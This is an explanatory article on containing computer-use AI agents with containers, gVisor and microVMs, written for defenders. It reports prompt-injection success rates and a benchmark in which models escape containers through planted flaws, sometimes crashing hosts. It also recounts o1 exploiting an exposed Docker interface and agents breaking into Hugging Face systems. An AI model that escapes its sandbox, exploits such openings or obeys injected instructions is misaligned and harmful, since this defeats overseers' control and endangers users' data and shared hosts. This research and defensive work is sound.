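# Containing computer-use agents in virtual machines: microVMs, virtual desktops and the limits of hypervisor isolation

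## Computer-use agents and what a sandbox must protect

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, keyboard, mouse and command line. People give these agents office work such as filling in web forms, editing spreadsheets, testing software and copying figures from one program into another. Since the agent uses the same controls as a person, it can do whatever its account on that machine can do, including things nobody wanted. The usual precaution is a sandbox, an environment that limits what the software running in it can read, change or contact. For an agent that needs a whole desktop, the sandbox is often a virtual machine, which is a computer implemented in software. It has its own operating system and runs on a physical computer that may host many other virtual machines.

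### One turn of the agent

The model acts on the desktop only through the harness, a program that sends the agent's observations to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. At the start of a turn, the harness sends the model the user's request, the session history and a screenshot. The model answers with an action in a fixed format, such as a left click at pixel (512, 742). The harness turns that into a real mouse event, then takes another screenshot and sends it to the model to begin the next turn. The loop stops when the model replies without requesting an action or when the harness reaches its turn limit.

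*Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, describes a toolset with 17 actions, including dragging, scrolling, pressing key combinations and zooming in on small text. Anthropic's model, Claude, typically has a command line and a text editor as well. It can also return a short batch of actions, such as clicking a field, typing into it and taking a screenshot, which the harness runs in order until one fails. Batches save time, but they allow a multistep operation to finish within a single turn. Developers who want a person to approve risky steps therefore have to put the check before each action, as Anthropic advises.

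OpenAI goes further with its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI still supports individual clicks and keystrokes, but recommends that the model write a script, which the harness runs in the desktop environment. A script can contain loops and conditions, so it may perform many actions between screenshots.

*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024), a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, models the loop between agent and machine as a partially observable Markov decision process. The machine is in a state $s_t$, which covers every file, process and window. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, usually a screenshot, and picks an action $a_t$, and the machine moves to the state $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$. Partial observability matters for safety because a screenshot shows only a small part of the state. An agent that has just overwritten a file in a closed folder may receive a screenshot identical to the last one.

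### More of a machine than code needs

An agent that only runs code can work with just a command line, a language interpreter and a folder, but one that works through a graphical interface needs more. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) gives the examples of third-party dashboards, admin panels and form-heavy workflows that have no public programming interface, so the agent has to use the same interface people do. For such work, Anthropic's reference desktop has a virtual display, a window manager, Firefox, the LibreOffice suite and a file manager.

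Giving an agent programs is a smaller problem than giving it the user's data and accounts, which it often needs too. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for copying live desktops, notes that an ordinary workspace holds browser cookies that keep the user logged in, keys for remote servers, access tokens, private documents and a route to internal company services. An agent working there can use all of it, whatever the task. The paper also reports that on OSWorld tasks, an unrestricted machine exposed over 400 system calls (the requests that programs make to the core of the operating system) and more than 100,000 files. The agent used roughly a quarter of the calls and a tiny fraction of the files, and so did people doing the same tasks.

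Some products accept that exposure. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes a research preview in which the agent opens programs and clicks on the user's own Mac. For developers building their own systems, however, Anthropic's first listed precaution is a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, and OpenAI recommends a fresh browser profile or an isolated desktop. But a fresh profile isn't logged in to any accounts, and many of the tasks people want done require a login.

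### Mistakes, planted instructions and the model's own choices

The simplest way an agent can cause harm is by a slip, such as pressing Delete when it means to press Save. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish slips from cases in which the agent misreads a harmless request and deliberately pursues a harmful course. In their main example, a user wants one account with limited rights, and the agent switches on password logins for the entire system, weakening the security of every account. Their search procedure drew harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku in up to 72.5% of the operating-system scenarios they started from. The procedure kept rewording harmless instructions until something went wrong, so the figure shows that an agent can cause harm without malicious instructions, but it doesn't estimate how often accidents happen in everyday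 use.

Prompt injection requires an attacker, but the attacker needs no access to the machine. They put instructions in a web page, document or search result that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Fixed injections rarely work on recent models. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of seven agents on 1,024 tasks, they succeeded on 0.5 to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the text in up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79 to 95% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something in an application, rather than corrupt an answer, succeeded less often, at 8% against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5. An attacker can make many attempts against an agent that reads the open web all day.

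The model may also choose a harmful action itself, because its training gave it goals its developers did not intend or because breaking a rule is the shortest way to finish the task. Agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations have already got around their isolation and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The user may also be malicious. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark of everyday safety hazards, classifies this case separately as misuse.

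### Why the cause does not matter to the sandbox

These cases call for different remedies in the model, but they look the same at the edge of the sandbox. A request to delete a file is the same whether a misplaced click, a poisoned web page or a scheming model produced it. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, therefore treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, regardless of cause. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, also treats the model as an untrusted component and argues that the rules containing it must hold however it behaves. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on the model's training, because training and injection detectors lower the risk but neither gives a guarantee.

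*Avalon-M1* (2026), a system for training groups of agents, gives its agents full administrator rights inside the sandbox, so an agent can rewrite almost anything there, including the compilers, the system libraries and the program that runs its commands. A checking tool inside the sandbox is therefore worthless, because the agent could replace it with one that hides the changes. Fingerprinting the tools does not help, because the program that computes the fingerprints is in the same sandbox. For this reason, Avalon-M1 keeps logs, reference answers and network rules outside. The harness, the program that supervises the agent, raises the same issue. Anthropic's reference implementation runs it in the same container as the desktop, while OpenAI's Daytona example runs it outside and only the clicking and typing happen inside. On the worst-case assumption, the second arrangement is clearly better,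 because an agent that takes over its desktop does not also gain control of the harness.

Designing a sandbox for a hostile agent makes it somewhat slower and less convenient, but also protects against mistakes. Someone worried only about mistakes could manage with a light sandbox and good backups, because an agent will not find a flaw in the operating system through a stray click. Given the injection figures, designing for a hostile agent looks like the right default for any agent that reads material from strangers.

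### Two boundaries

Prasakis describes two boundaries around a sandbox. The south boundary separates the sandbox from the host, the physical machine it runs on, and is meant to stop the agent from installing malware there or touching files it isn't allowed to access. The north boundary separates the sandbox from every other machine, on the internet or the local network. It protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and other people from an agent that uses the sandbox to launch attacks.

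An employee asks an agent to file the expense report for a work trip. The agent runs in a virtual machine on the employee's laptop, with copies of the receipts, a spreadsheet program and a browser logged in to the company's expense site. One receipt, a PDF from a hotel, contains a hidden instruction to download and run a program, and the agent follows it inside the virtual machine. The south boundary keeps the program away from the rest of the laptop, including saved passwords, family photographs and other clients' files. But the program can reach the receipts and the login, and only the north boundary can keep those from leaving the virtual machine, for example with a rule that allows connections only to the expense site. The same rule stops the program from attacking another company's server.

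Neither boundary stops the agent from claiming €1,840 for a €184 room, because the expense site is a permitted destination and submitting forms is the agent's job. Data can also cross the north boundary before anyone presses Submit. OpenAI counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it.

A boundary also doesn't protect what the user shares through it. If the employee had shared the receipts folder directly from the laptop, deleting files in the virtual machine would have deleted the originals. SideKernel shares the current folder this way, and Prasakis accepts the risk because users of coding agents expect this behavior. SideKernel also has only coarse control over the north boundary, through a single switch that blocks all traffic except to the model's provider. Prasakis kept the provider's login credentials out of the sandbox, but the program has had no formal security review.

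### How many people use a sandbox

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people online, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) ran the agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 had never tried. Of the 35, 21 had never considered it and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Current and former sandbox users complained mainly about setting up the network, rebuilding their working environment from scratch and moving files in and out.

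Prasakis calls the survey informal and warns against generalising from it. He recruited through his professional network, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech's online forums, and a third of the coding-agent users worked in security. He expects actual use to be well below 38%. The share also depends on what counts as using a sandbox. Seven of the 35 who had "never" used one said the sandbox built into their coding agent was enough, and counting them would raise the share to 33 of 68, nearly half. With numbers this small, the safest conclusion is that many people run agents directly on their own machines, even in a security-minded group.

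### Terms

The *kernel* is the core of an operating system and controls memory, devices and processes. Ordinary programs cannot access the disk or network card directly, so they make a *system call*, a request to the kernel to do something such as open a file or send data.

A *container* is a group of processes with a restricted view of a machine. It has its own files and list of running programs, but its system calls go to the host's kernel, which it shares with everything else on the machine. An *escape* happens when software in a sandbox gains the ability to read or act on the host outside it, and agents have already escaped from containers.

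The *host* is the physical machine and its operating system, and the *guest* is the system running inside the virtual machine, with its own kernel. The *hypervisor* is the software that uses special support in the processor to run guests and keep their memory separate. Linux has a built-in hypervisor called KVM. A *virtual machine monitor*, or VMM, is the host program that sets up one virtual machine and supplies its virtual devices, such as a disk and a network card. QEMU is a widely used VMM. Older writing uses "hypervisor" and "virtual machine monitor" interchangeably.

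A *microVM* is a virtual machine with very few virtual devices. It starts fast and exposes little code to the guest, so a hostile guest has less to attack. A *virtual desktop* is a complete graphical session that a person or model views remotely. It runs in a virtual machine or a container.

### Virtual machines as a security boundary

IBM developed virtual machines in the 1960s so that many people could share one expensive mainframe, and released the best-known system, VM/370, in 1972. Creasy's *The Origin of the VM/370 Time-sharing System* describes each user as having what seemed to be a separate computer. By 1974 computer scientists had a formal test for which processors could support virtual machines. Roughly, when a guest tried to run an instruction that could change a program's share of the machine, or whose result depended on that share, the processor had to hand control to the monitor,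 the software that manages the virtual machines. All other instructions could run directly at full speed while the monitor kept control of every resource.

Security soon became a reason in itself to use virtual machines. Military users kept data of different secrecy levels on physically separate computers, and researchers proposed replacing these with separate virtual machines on one computer. Seawright and MacKinnon (1979) wrote that virtual machines on IBM's VM/370 were highly isolated, provided they did not use certain interfaces to communicate with each other. The same condition applies to the shared receipts folder.

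Qubes OS brought the idea to the personal computer. Joanna Rutkowska, a Polish researcher who had found holes in the Xen hypervisor, released an early version with her company Invisible Things Lab in April 2010, as Vervloesem (2010) reported in *Qubes*. Qubes OS still runs on Xen, and it splits a user's activities among lightweight virtual machines so that an attacker who takes over one does not get the others. Qubes OS's *Security design goals* state that there is no isolation between programs in the same virtual machine. If an agent uses a browser on the open web and a mailbox in the same virtual machine, an attacker who takes over one can therefore reach the other.

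Cloud providers depend on the virtual machine boundary every day because they run code from unrelated customers on the same physical machines. Any of those customers may have full rights inside a virtual machine and bad intentions. Amazon built a microVM monitor called Firecracker for its short-running services, and according to Prasakis, the large hosted sandboxes for AI agents, such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox, also use microVMs.

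## Containers and the shared kernel

A container shares the host's kernel, so it starts faster and uses less memory than a virtual machine, which runs its own. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues note in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) that much of the open-source software for AI agents relies on ordinary containers for their speed and compatibility. Most of it uses Docker, a popular program for building and starting containers. However, a flaw in the shared kernel puts everything on the machine at risk.

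### Building a container

On Linux, a program called a container runtime builds a container from several kernel features. Suppose the employee with the expense report runs the agent in a container on a Linux laptop instead of in a virtual machine.

The runtime starts an ordinary process and gives it new *namespaces*, which are private versions of things that all processes would otherwise share. *How containers work*, a developer guide from the radio telescope observatory SKAO, lists namespaces for processes, for the network and for the disks and folders visible to a program. Inside the container, the agent's first process is number 1, and the only other processes visible are the ones it starts. On the host, the same process might be number 48211, one of several hundred that include the employee's email program.

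The runtime then puts the process in a *control group*, which caps its use of memory, processor time and other resources. In an example from the consultancy Xebia, a container gets 256 MB of memory, one processor core and at most 100 processes. A desktop with a browser would need far more memory, but a cap is still useful because it makes a runaway program slow down its own container rather than the whole laptop.

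Next the runtime takes away privileges. Linux divides an administrator's powers into about 40 *capabilities*, such as setting the clock or loading new code into the kernel. A container normally keeps only a few of them. The runtime can also map the container's administrator to an ordinary user on the host. The security firm ivision found that Docker advises running programs as an ordinary user inside the container and mapping only where that is impossible, while LXC, an older container system, puts the mapping first. LXC's order suits agents better, since many of them need administrator rights in the sandbox to install software. With the mapping, an agent that escaped through a careless setting would usually have only an ordinary user's rights on the host.

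The last item is the system-call filter, a short program that the kernel runs before each system call and that can refuse calls the container does not need. NCC Group, another security firm, adds mandatory access control to the list, meaning fixed rules about which files and resources a program may use. These rules apply even to the container's administrator.

### One system call

When the agent presses Ctrl+S to save the finished spreadsheet, LibreOffice has to open the file on disk. The program puts the number of the "open file" call in one of the processor's registers and the details, including where to find the file's name, in others. It then executes a special instruction that switches the processor to its privileged mode and makes it jump to an address the kernel stored when the laptop started. *Gvisor inside* (2018), a set of notes on the source code, describes how the kernel's entry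 code then uses the call's number to look up the matching function in a table.

The kernel runs the container's filter before that lookup. If the filter allows the call, the function uses the container's namespace to find the folder on the real disk that appears in the container as "/home/agent". It then checks that the process has permission to write there and returns a number that LibreOffice uses for the file from then on.

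All of this happens in the host's kernel, which also serves the employee's other programs from the same memory. The namespaces change what the agent's programs can see, and the filter limits the system calls they can make, but the programs still call the host's kernel directly.

### A flaw or a careless setting

The kernel's memory holds the records that define every container, including the namespaces and privileges of each process. If a bug in the function that opens files let a hostile program overwrite those records, the program could give itself full privileges, leave its namespaces, and control the laptop and every other container on it. Microsoft warns developers that a kernel is not a sufficient boundary between customers who may be hostile to each other. Windows can run a container on the shared kernel or inside a small virtual machine, and Microsoft counts only the virtual machine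 as a security boundary, according to *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (2022), a commentary on the payment-card industry's guidance.

Filters help with this, but only partly. The desktop agents that Huang and colleagues studied needed only about a hundred system calls, so a good filter could block the rest, but a flaw in any of that hundred would still be exploitable. The developers of gVisor, an alternative to the ordinary container, describe a program behind such a filter as "only one system call away from host compromise". They add that each filter has to fit its program closely, and that some calls cover so many operations that allowing them permits a great deal. They have a product to promote, but their point about broad calls is hard to dispute. A tight filter is also especially hard to write for a general-purpose desktop, because nobody knows in advance which programs the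 agent will open.

A container can also fail without any bug. The person who sets it up may give it too many privileges, writable access to a sensitive host folder, or access to the control interface of the container software, which runs with administrator rights on the host. Developers do these things for convenience, often to get a program working. Marchand and colleagues describe such a mistake from 2024. During a hacking exercise set by OpenAI, its o1 model found a Docker control interface that someone had left open on the machine running the test, and used it to read protected files.

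### Testing whether agents can get out

In March 2026, Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures how well models find and use such openings. They have since updated it. In each trial, an agent gets a command line in a container, usually with administrator rights, and instructions to read a file on the machine outside the container. That machine is a virtual machine, so an agent that gets out of the container still can't reach the real host. The agent succeeds only if it submits the exact text of the file.

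The researchers planted a known weakness in each of the 18 tasks. Four weaknesses are in orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines, eight are in the container runtime or its settings, and six concern the host's kernel. A security expert rated the tasks from 1 (an obvious misconfiguration) to 5 (a flaw that takes deep knowledge of the system to exploit), and two other experts checked the ratings.

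Each model had five trials per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per trial. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Each escaped in 40% of trials at difficulty 3 and in none at difficulties 4 and 5. Only six of the 18 tasks are rated 1 or 2, so both models must have escaped in nearly every trial of those tasks to reach totals near 50%.

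That is probably the most important result for anyone running agents, because the easy tasks are mostly the ordinary setup mistakes described above. Smaller models also completed some of the easy tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of all trials and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, in 16%. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a lot of them.

Success also depended on whether the model kept trying. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of trials, far fewer than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also stopped early in 92% of its failed trials, and phrases typical of a refusal appeared in about 46% of all its trials, so unwillingness may account for part of the gap. That unwillingness isn't a reliable safeguard, because the model often returned to the task after objecting and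 finished it.

While developing the benchmark, the researchers made setup mistakes of their own, and models found four unplanned ways to escape. Two used default login details that the researchers had left on the surrounding virtual machine, and the other two used a different kernel flaw from the intended one. The team fixed all four, but they show how easily even security specialists can leave a vulnerability in a container. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* draws the same lesson.

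#### The update

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all 18 tasks at least once in five trials. It had up to 100 million tokens per trial, 40 times the original budget. Marchand and colleagues compare its 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5. They describe the 56% as a share of "samples", but it is probably the share of tasks solved at least once, because it matches 10 of 18 tasks and they report elsewhere that Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49% of trials. Part of the jump from 56% to 100% may come from the larger budget, because success in the original tests rose steadily as models used more tokens.

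Mythos Preview still failed 14 trials, about 16% if all 90 were run. In all 14, the agent had crashed the sandbox while trying to break out. Crashes also occurred in 65% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, 63% of GPT-5.4 Pro's and 47% of GPT-5.5's. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would attract attention and stop the agent. That's fair if somebody is monitoring the system. But some of the crashes took down the whole virtual machine, usually after an attack on its kernel, and on a shared host that would have stopped every other container too.

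#### From planted flaws to real systems

The benchmark doesn't estimate how often an agent would escape from a well-maintained system. A host with current patches and careful settings would have had none of the 18 security holes tested, and the researchers left out undiscovered flaws. They also told the agents to escape, and nobody monitored the agents or tried to stop them. The benchmark excluded escapes through a hypervisor, which other tests cover.

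The tests may understate the danger in some ways, because the agents had no web search, no memory between attempts and only simple software around them. When the researchers told Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for, its success on the hard tasks roughly doubled. GPT-5 gained little from the same hints once it had used about 100,000 tokens. For Opus at least, much of the difficulty was in finding the weakness, and an attacker who already knew of one could describe it to the agent in a prompt injection.

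Patching and careful configuration would close all the holes the benchmark tests, and they take little work compared with redesigning the sandbox. But every host has to be patched and configured correctly at all times, and even then a kernel flaw that has no patch yet remains open. Marchand and colleagues advise agent developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default, which seems right for an agent that may turn hostile.

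### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source project that Google started, puts a second kernel between the agent's programs and the host's. Google's engineers wrote it as an ordinary program in Go, a language that prevents most of the memory errors attackers exploit in kernels written in C. Its main component, the Sentry, intercepts every system call from the sandbox and answers it with its own code. It never passes a call straight through to the host.

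When a program requests its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own list of the sandbox's processes and returns it without involving the host's kernel. Other requests need the host. If one program in the sandbox is waiting for data from another, the Sentry may have the host's kernel pause the waiting program until the data arrives. The agent can't choose the details of the Sentry's request to the host, so it can't easily shape one to trigger a flaw in the host's kernel.

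The Sentry can intercept system calls in two ways. By default, it uses the Linux feature behind system-call filters, configured to hand each call to the Sentry. This method needs no virtualization support and works well inside a virtual machine. The other method uses KVM. *Gvisor inside* explains that gVisor then changes the stored address that the processor jumps to on a system call, so that the processor runs gVisor's code instead of the Linux kernel's.

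The Sentry runs in its own namespaces and under its own system-call filter. Under the strictest settings, it cannot open files or create network connections on the host, and a separate helper process opens the files the sandbox is allowed to use. To break out, an attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry and then exploit a flaw in the host kernel reachable through the few calls the Sentry can make. The Sentry and the host kernel share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to work on both.

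#### What gVisor costs

Programs that read and write a lot of data run more slowly because every call passes through the Sentry. Northflank, a cloud-hosting company, puts the slowdown at 10 to 30% compared with ordinary containers, depending on the work. Programs that mostly calculate slow down less. The range is a rough guide, so developers would need to measure their own programs.

Compatibility may be a bigger nuisance for computer-use agents. gVisor supports only the Linux features its developers have reimplemented, and they deliberately leave out specialised ones. A coding agent might never need the missing features, but an agent with a whole desktop may open dozens of programs, any of which could depend on one. Unlike a typical virtual machine, though, gVisor doesn't have to start a full Linux kernel or set aside a block of memory for each sandbox.

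#### What gVisor leaves exposed

gVisor deals with some careless settings better than others. If someone leaves too many privileges on a container, the agent can use them only on gVisor's own imitation of the system, for example to change the sandbox's clock and not the laptop's. If someone shares the wrong folder, though, gVisor gives the agent access to it as instructed. It offers no protection against side channels, which leak data through timing or other effects of the shared processor. It also can't help if a flaw in the software that launches containers starts one without gVisor.

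gVisor's developers call virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation" in their introduction to gVisor. However, their *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system more or less secure, and notes that the host software behind a virtual machine's devices can be more complex than a simple system call. Northflank rates gVisor below microVMs for actively hostile programs, because the sandbox has no Linux kernel of its own and no virtual hardware around it. Which is safer depends heavily on how many virtual devices the virtual machine has. gVisor is clearly stronger than an ordinary container against flaws in the host's kernel, but Marchand and colleagues tested only ordinary containers, so their benchmark does not measure the difference.

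### When a container is enough

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises using a hypervisor as a minimum, with containers inside it to remove network access and privileges that the program doesn't need. Marchand and colleagues cite its 2022 and 2024 guidance for this. The later document, which LexisNexis' *LNB News 02/02/2024* (2024) dates to 2 February 2024, covers business software in containers generally, so the advice didn't start with AI agents.

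In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC published interim advice on agents, with formal guidance to follow. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk uses and warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also recommends a separate kernel, but not as a first priority. NVIDIA's security testers make three other controls mandatory: blocking connections to arbitrary sites, changes to files outside the agent's working folder, and changes to configuration files anywhere. They reason that these controls stop the most serious prompt injection attacks, many of which need no kernel flaw. That order makes sense for a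 developer with a day to spend on security, and it doesn't contradict the NCSC's advice, because a separate kernel and network rules guard different boundaries.

Containers still make sense when the people running them trust the software inside. A company that tests its own reviewed code mainly needs to keep one test from interfering with another, and containers do that quickly and with little overhead. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, suggests putting tasks that need the same level of security on the same machine, physical or virtual, and using separate machines for the rest. Under that rule, several agents working for one employee with the same files and logins could reasonably run in separate containers inside one virtual machine. An agent that broke out of its container would gain little access that it didn't already have. Agents working for different customers would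 each need their own virtual machine.

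## Virtual machines, microVMs and the separate kernel

An agent in a virtual machine has its own kernel. If it takes over that kernel, it controls the guest but must still get past the hypervisor and the VMM to reach the host. The difficulty depends on how well the processor isolates the guest from the host and how much host software handles the guest's requests.

### Guest mode and host mode

A program can run one computer inside another by reading each of the guest's instructions and imitating it. *Containers and virtual machines* (2025), MIT lecture notes on operating systems, points out that this is slow. The 1974 test for processors assumed a faster method, in which ordinary instructions run directly on the processor. The processor stops the guest only at privileged instructions, such as a switch to a different memory map, so that the monitor can imitate them. Kernels use privileged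 instructions so often that these interruptions still slow the guest down.

Current Intel and AMD processors have a host mode, which Intel calls root mode, for running the host's kernel and programs, and a guest mode for running the guest's. In guest mode, the guest's kernel can execute most privileged instructions without interruption because they change only the guest's own processor settings. To run the guest, KVM executes an instruction that makes the processor save the host's settings, load the guest's and continue from where the guest last stopped. When control returns to the host, the processor restores the host's settings, so the guest's changes to its own settings don't carry over.

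A system call inside the guest therefore never leaves the guest. When LibreOffice opens a file, the processor switches to the guest's kernel and stays in guest mode. By MIT's count, the same program in an ordinary Docker container could make all but 44 of about 350 system calls to the host's kernel.

The VMM sets up the guest through requests to KVM. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) groups these requests by what they apply to. Some create a virtual machine, others lay out one machine's memory and give it virtual processors, and the rest control a single virtual processor. Each virtual processor is a thread of the VMM, so the host's kernel divides processor time among guests much as it does among ordinary programs.

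### Two layers of page tables

The kernel keeps a page table that translates each program's addresses into real memory addresses, one page (usually 4 KiB) at a time. In a virtual machine the processor translates twice. The guest's table turns a program's address into a guest address, and a second table, which KVM maintains, turns the guest address into a real one.

Suppose the agent's virtual machine has 2 GiB of memory, or 524,288 pages, on a laptop with 16 GiB. When LibreOffice reads a cell of the expense sheet, the guest's page table maps the cell's address to guest page 5,000, and KVM's table maps that page to page 3,812,407 of the laptop's memory.

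The guest's kernel can write anything in the first table, but it can't see or change KVM's second table. An agent that had taken over that kernel could point an entry at guest page 900,000 to look for the employee's saved passwords, but KVM's table has no entry for that page, so the processor would stop the read. Writing a real address into the first table wouldn't work either, because the processor would treat it as a guest address and translate it again. According to MIT, the guest cannot escape if the host configures everything properly, so the guarantee depends on KVM's code and the processor working correctly.

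KVM fills in the second table gradually. When the guest first accesses one of its 524,288 pages, the host finds a free page of real memory and adds the entry. A guest that has never used most of its 2 GiB therefore takes up much less than 2 GiB on the host.

### Exits

A switch from guest mode back to host mode is called an exit. The guest causes one when it touches a page that has no entry yet or an address that belongs to a virtual device. A few instructions also cause exits, including the one that reports the processor's features, because the host may want to hide some of those features. The processor records the reason for each exit, and KVM reads it and either handles the exit itself or passes it to the VMM.

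Exits take time, so designers try to keep them rare. They also matter for security, because after an exit, host software often has to act on values the guest chose.

### One disk write

Suppose the agent's desktop runs under Firecracker, the microVM monitor that Amazon Web Services (AWS) built, and the agent presses Ctrl+S to save the expense sheet.

1. LibreOffice makes a system call to the guest's kernel, which works out which blocks of the virtual disk the file occupies. No host code runs.
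2. The guest's disk driver puts a request in a queue in the guest's memory. The request gives the first block to write, where in guest memory the data is, and how long it is. The format follows virtio, a standard for virtual devices. The driver then writes to an address belonging to the virtual disk to announce the request.
3. That write causes an exit. KVM, the first piece of host code involved, identifies the address and notifies the VMM. It handles the announcement but not the spreadsheet.
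4. The VMM's disk code, the second piece, reads the request. A hostile guest could put anything in the queue, so the code has to check that the blocks exist on the disk and that the data lies inside the guest's memory. It then writes the data to an ordinary file on the host that serves as the virtual disk. Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, describes the virtual disk as just file reads and writes on the host.
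5. The host's kernel, the third piece, puts the data in that file through its own file system and disk driver.
6. The VMM records the result in the queue and has KVM interrupt the guest, whose driver picks it up.

Firecracker gives the guest a disk of numbered blocks instead of access to a host folder. The host's file system therefore handles one big file and positions within it, never the guest's file names, folders, links or permissions. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) explain in *Firecracker* that they chose this design because file systems are large and complex. The whole disk device, including the queue handling, took about 1,400 lines of code.

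The 2020 version also did not carry out the guest's requests to flush data to the physical disk, so the spreadsheet could appear saved before its data was safe from a power cut.

### QEMU and Firecracker

QEMU is the general-purpose choice. It emulates more than 40 devices, including sound cards, video cards and USB controllers, and can run almost any operating system. Supporting all this took over 1.4 million lines of code by 2020, most of it in C. The guest can reach the code for any device its virtual machine includes, even if the agent doesn't need it.

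AWS wrote Firecracker for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs, and released the code in December 2018. The engineers started from crosvm, Google's virtual machine monitor for Chrome OS, and removed what they did not need, including the USB and graphics drivers. The 2020 version gave the guest a network card, disks, a serial port and just enough of a keyboard controller to request a reboot. It had no BIOS, the firmware that normally starts a computer. Instead, Firecracker loads a Linux kernel directly into the guest's memory and starts it. It has since gained a few more devices, such as a direct communication channel between guest and host.

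Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than QEMU, and is written in Rust, which rules out most memory errors. Both programs also rely on KVM, and counting its 120,000 lines on each side brings the reduction to about 89%. They also depend on the rest of the host's Linux kernel to schedule processors, write files and send network traffic. AWS accepted that dependence because Linux's components had been used for decades and AWS staff knew how to run them.

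#### The jail around the VMM

Firecracker's designers also planned for a guest taking over the VMM. Before the guest starts, a program called the jailer puts the Firecracker process in a sandbox. It gives the process a folder containing little besides Firecracker and the files that guest needs, then separate namespaces and minimal privileges. Finally, it applies a filter that allows 24 system calls, each only with particular arguments, and 30 types of device-control request, most of which go to KVM.

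These are the same tools that build a container, but they work much better here because Firecracker is a single program and its developers know exactly what it needs. An agent that exploited a flaw in the disk code would still be confined to the jail. To escape, it would need a second flaw, in the small part of the host's kernel it could still reach. A flaw in KVM is more serious because KVM is part of the host's kernel, so the jail doesn't contain it.

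MIT gives 36 system calls for Firecracker, 53 to 68 for gVisor's Sentry and more than 300 for an ordinary container. Its Firecracker figure probably differs from AWS's because it comes from a separate study. QEMU can need up to 270. Counting calls is a crude measure of risk, since one complicated call can contain more bugs than ten simple ones. But Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in heavily used code, and in their experience a VMM mostly uses that code, so the calls Firecracker can still make are probably among the safer ones.

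### Other monitors

Cloud Hypervisor shares much of its code with Firecracker but has a broader purpose. According to Northflank, it runs both Windows and Linux guests and works with Microsoft's hypervisor as well as KVM. For an agent that has to use Windows programs, it is a better fit than Firecracker and avoids the need for a more general system like QEMU.

Kata Containers lets ordinary container tools start containers inside a virtual machine, and relies on an existing VMM to run that machine. A company that already manages its software as containers can therefore add a separate kernel without changing much else. Northflank runs most of its sandboxes on Kata, with Cloud Hypervisor as the VMM. PipeOps' *fc-cri Architecture & Design Document* puts Kata's overhead at 160 MB or more per virtual machine and at least half a second to start, though PipeOps is developing a lighter rival.

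libkrun packages a small VMM as a library, so a developer can build it into another program and have that program start a process in its own microVM. It uses KVM on Linux and Apple's hypervisor on a Mac. The program that contains the library handles the guest's requests, so a developer needs to restrict that program too, as AWS does with Firecracker.

Apple provides two virtualization layers on the Mac. The lower one, the Hypervisor framework, gives a VMM access to the processor's guest mode, roughly as KVM does on Linux. The higher one, the Virtualization framework, supplies a ready-made VMM with virtual disks, network cards and a display, and runs Linux and macOS guests. It is closed source, so outsiders can't inspect it as they can QEMU or Firecracker, but developers who use it don't have to write their own virtual devices.

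### How quickly a guest starts

In 2020, Agache and colleagues reported figures for Firecracker that people still quote: it started a guest in under 125 milliseconds, used less than 5 MB of extra memory per guest and could create up to 150 guests a second on one host.

The boot tests measured the time until the guest's kernel started its first program, which only reported that it had started. The guests had 256 MB of memory, one virtual processor, no network and a stripped-down kernel. Adding a network card took about 20 milliseconds more. Using Ubuntu's standard Linux kernel added 900 milliseconds, partly because it looked for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have. A trimmed build of QEMU took about twice as long as Firecracker did with its settings already loaded, but still less than a second. The choice of kernel therefore affected boot time more than the choice of VMM.

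Northflank gives a more recent figure of less than 100 milliseconds for Cloud Hypervisor. Oracle compared Firecracker running directly on a physical server with Firecracker running inside a rented virtual machine, which is called nested virtualization. Processor speed differed by about 3%, but random disk reads ran at 257 MiB a second on the physical server and 144 MiB a second in the nested guest. A team that rents ordinary cloud machines for its agents should expect a slowdown mainly when the agents work with many files.

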